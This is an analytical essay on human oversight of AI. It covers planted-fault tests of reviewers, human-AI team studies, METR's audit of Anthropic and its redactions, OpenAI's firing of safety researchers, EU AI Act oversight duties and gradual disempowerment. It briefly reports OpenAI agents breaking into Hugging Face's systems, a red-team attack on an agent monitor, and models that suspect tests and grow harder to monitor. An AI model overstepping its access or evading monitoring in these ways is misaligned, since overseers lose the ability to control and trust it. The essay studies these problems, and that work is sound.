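Hospitals can at least study whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, because they count what doctors find without it. Software companies could do the same by planting known faults in some changes, turning off the AI reviewer and recording how many faults people catch. Reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 planted faults in each of the two periods compared, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of developers. This would also give reviewers regular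 practice.

### When a human reviewer makes things worse

Practice matters because people add the most when they are good at the task themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

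The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI system alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time on both of these:

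| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI system and when to trust themselves. People who could barely spot fake reviews often overruled the system when it was right.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023. It reappeared with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171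 results, because few experiments tested the AI system by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

The newer analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to Gholinejad's plan to have people make the decisions and machines make the individual changes, although dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

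As AI systems improve, code review will become less like the bird task and more like the hotel-review task. A manager who cares only about average accuracy would then drop the human reviewer. That could be a serious mistake if the reviewer is there to stop a rare act of sabotage, which would hardly affect the average. But a reviewer who can't tell sabotage from ordinary code offers no protection either. The experiments covered single sessions, so they don't show whether good judges gradually become poor ones by working with AI.

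### What mathematicians want to pass on

Mathematicians face the same problem with proofs. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. A solution used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new, and understanding was the real goal.

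STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public and names its authors. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

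The video resembles a comprehension audit, except that nobody asks follow-up questions, and the author can choose what to talk about and read from a script that AI wrote. Still, people may hesitate to put their name and face to a paper they can't explain. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November, about twice as many as in previous years.

Some AI enthusiasts want to go further and translate all of mathematics into a language like Lean now, as a legacy for future generations. Seven experts in this kind of work replied in October with *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support the goal but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage.

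They argue that nobody seriously doubted most of these theorems, so a formal version is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. They give the example of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in higher dimensions. While a team was carefully formalising her results, the company Math, Inc. produced a finished version with AI. Cleaning up the company's code proved more trouble than starting again, so the team threw it away and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard is likewise continuing his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, despite the 13 million lines that Anthropic has already published.

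Avigad and colleagues say that a lousy formalisation is worse than none. This seems too strong as a claim about the code, because a machine-checked proof is still a proof, and the sphere-packing team could discard what it didn't want. Their argument about incentives is more convincing. Once a company has announced that a theorem has been formalised, a young mathematician has a harder time getting credit or funding for spending three years on a version that people can learn from.

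They would rather AI systems and people built one well-organised library together. AI systems would write formal proofs as they work, Lean would reject the mistakes, and people would keep improving the definitions so that others can build on them. This would take longer than turning every textbook into code as fast as possible, but students who inherit the library could learn to recognise a wrong definition. If they instead inherited millions of lines that no person had read, they would have to ask an AI system whether the definitions were right.

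## Outside auditors and legal duties of human oversight

Even when an AI company reviews its own work well, outsiders mostly have to trust its account of what its models can do and how carefully its staff check them. An outside auditor can examine the company's internal records and publish its own findings. One of the most thorough attempts so far, at Anthropic in autumn 2026, assessed how much AI is speeding up AI development.

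### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

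METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can mark. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

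Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

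METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

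### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The published version shows the benchmark estimate and how much it changes under different assumptions, which is enough to conclude that progress has probably sped up, by anywhere from slightly to threefold. METR's main finding is firmer, but it also draws on evidence that outsiders can't see. Bot Mutiny lists this evidence as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic for the main finding,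 which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

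Anthropic's reason is plausible, because describing how AI speeds up its research could help rivals go faster while its chief executive is asking the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind any particular redaction. Byrne has the better argument about a confidential copy, because letting a few members of parliament read it in private wouldn't speed up anyone's research unless somebody leaked it.

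METR could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report now, as Sutherland did for the exported Riemann proof. If Anthropic released the report in a few years, when its secrets were out of date, anyone could check that nobody had altered it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

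Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

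The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure research speed that precisely. A reader who saw "not yet" was unlikely to guess that the company thought it might already be past 2. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this, which makes it the audit's clearest success. The episode also shows a weakness in thresholds that depend on a best guess. A company could instead commit to act once there is, say, a one in four chance that it has passed the threshold.

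An auditor can also find that a company's conclusion is right but its reasons are inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### What makes an auditor independent

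An auditor needs access, expertise, funding without conditions, and freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise and independence, and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company.

METR had unusually good access at Anthropic. Six of its employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic could turn down requests, and halfway through METR's work it dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. An auditor who looks only where the company allows can't rule out problems elsewhere. METR wrote of a 2025 review that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

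Auditors depend less on what a company chooses to tell them if they can attack its defences themselves. METR's *Updates* page describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Auditors can face conflicts of interest because the people who know enough to audit a frontier company are the people it would like to hire. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was the right response, but the problem will recur as long as auditors and AI companies recruit from the same small group.

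METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, apart from free use of their models. It is funded by donations, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Ordinary accounting firms take fees from the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy. METR doesn't have that reason, but it needs companies to invite it back, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it access. A legal right of entry would solve this problem, unlike more donations.

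The terms for publishing also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. Even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative as a group. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three worst, readers would see seven favourable ones and might never learn that the others existed. The November terms were better because METR could at least disclose that evidence was missing and describe it in general terms.

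Ajeya Cotra, who devised sandwiching and now works at METR, argues for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says readers should see enough of the evidence to make the difficult judgments themselves, so that they have to trust evaluators only not to lie. This would also let people learn which evaluators are good. She thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its report on how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Anthropic assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of it.

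Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent job for auditors, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risks and publish what they find. Her view seems right for now, although METR's comparison of the two August reports shows that checking a company's claims is already worthwhile when they contain numbers.

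### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn much of what they know by talking to staff, who need to know what they may say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the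 company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what instructions the researchers had and what they told METR. A company needs rules about confidential information even during an audit, but other employees may now hesitate before answering an auditor's question, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may disclose and that nobody will be punished for staying within those limits.

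### A deadline for hiring auditors

Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

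Each company is supposed to have an auditor by 1 January 2027, which will be easy to confirm. How much the auditors can do will depend on their contracts, which will determine, for example, whether they can question staff in private and whether the company can block publication. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the first auditors may have to negotiate their access before they know what they will be checking.

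### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

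Article 14 requires a form of cross-checking. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This should catch careless mistakes, but both people may wrongly confirm a match with someone who looks very like the suspect.

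The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Research inside an AI company is not on the list, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to oversee the work that METR examined at Anthropic.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people often can't perform the oversight these policies assign them. They rely too heavily on the algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and can seldom tell the two apart. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who approves its decisions.

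Suppose a welfare office has a system that flags suspected fraud, and an official must approve each flag before payments stop. With 80 flags in a seven-hour day, she has about five minutes for each. She can't see why the system flagged a family, and her manager questions her only when she overrules it. If she wrongly cuts off that family, the office will blame her, although the people who bought the system and set her workload had far more control over the result.

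Training a human overseer about automation bias may not help much. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues tested knew that GPT-4 made mistakes, but their checking didn't improve on its answers.

One reply is that a person in the loop can be useful without catching many errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including taking responsibility, slowing a process down and treating the people affected with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person is meant to play. The family might well value the chance to explain itself to an official, but families whose cases she approves without contacting them don't get that chance.

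Others accept that oversight often fails and ask what would make it work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The official in the welfare office lacks at least access to the relevant facts. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing the surrounding institutions on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives, with measures such as collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

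These replies don't refute most of Green's evidence, and they are compatible with his remedy. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that people can carry out the proposed oversight. The public would then get to review and approve the agency's case. The welfare office could test the official with planted cases, much as a software company could test its code reviewers. If she catches few of the wrong flags, the office shouldn't describe her approval as a safeguard.

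### When models suspect a test

Auditors and overseers both rely on tests of a system's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested and are becoming harder to monitor. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

A legal duty to oversee an AI system achieves little if the overseer can't find out what the system has been doing. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise.

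### Losing influence with every check passed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over society even if these problems were solved, the auditors saw everything and every AI system did what its owner wanted. No AI system would have to lie or seize power for this to happen. Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, co-wrote the paper.

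Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has good reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a general strike would hurt it badly. If AI later does most of the work and the revenue comes from a few owners of data centres, the government can neglect everyone else without much harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens.

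When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in others. Companies run mostly by AI could use their profits to press for laws that suit them, and those laws could make it harder for people to regain control of the economy. Each step might look sensible, because a company or country that insisted on slower human decisions would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a whole society could lose the ability to choose, as the railway with faultless timetables did, and that people might not be able to reverse it.

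Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that this would happen if developers had solved the problem of making each AI system serve its user. People would then have excellent AI advisers to warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. This is a strong reply to scenarios in which nobody notices the loss, but a weaker one to scenarios driven by competition, because a minister may know where a policy leads and still fear what will happen if other countries adopt it first.

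People might also keep their influence without working. Pensioners in most countries do no paid work, but they own property, they vote, and politicians are careful not to annoy them. If people in general owned shares in the AI economy and kept their votes, they could live like pensioners. But today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and nobody knows how long a government would respect the property and votes of people it didn't need.

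Neither side can settle the question from past experience, since no society has yet been able to do without most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, so that people can act while they still can. Some measures are simple, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. It is harder to tell whether a finance minister who signs a budget drafted by AI could have produced a different one.
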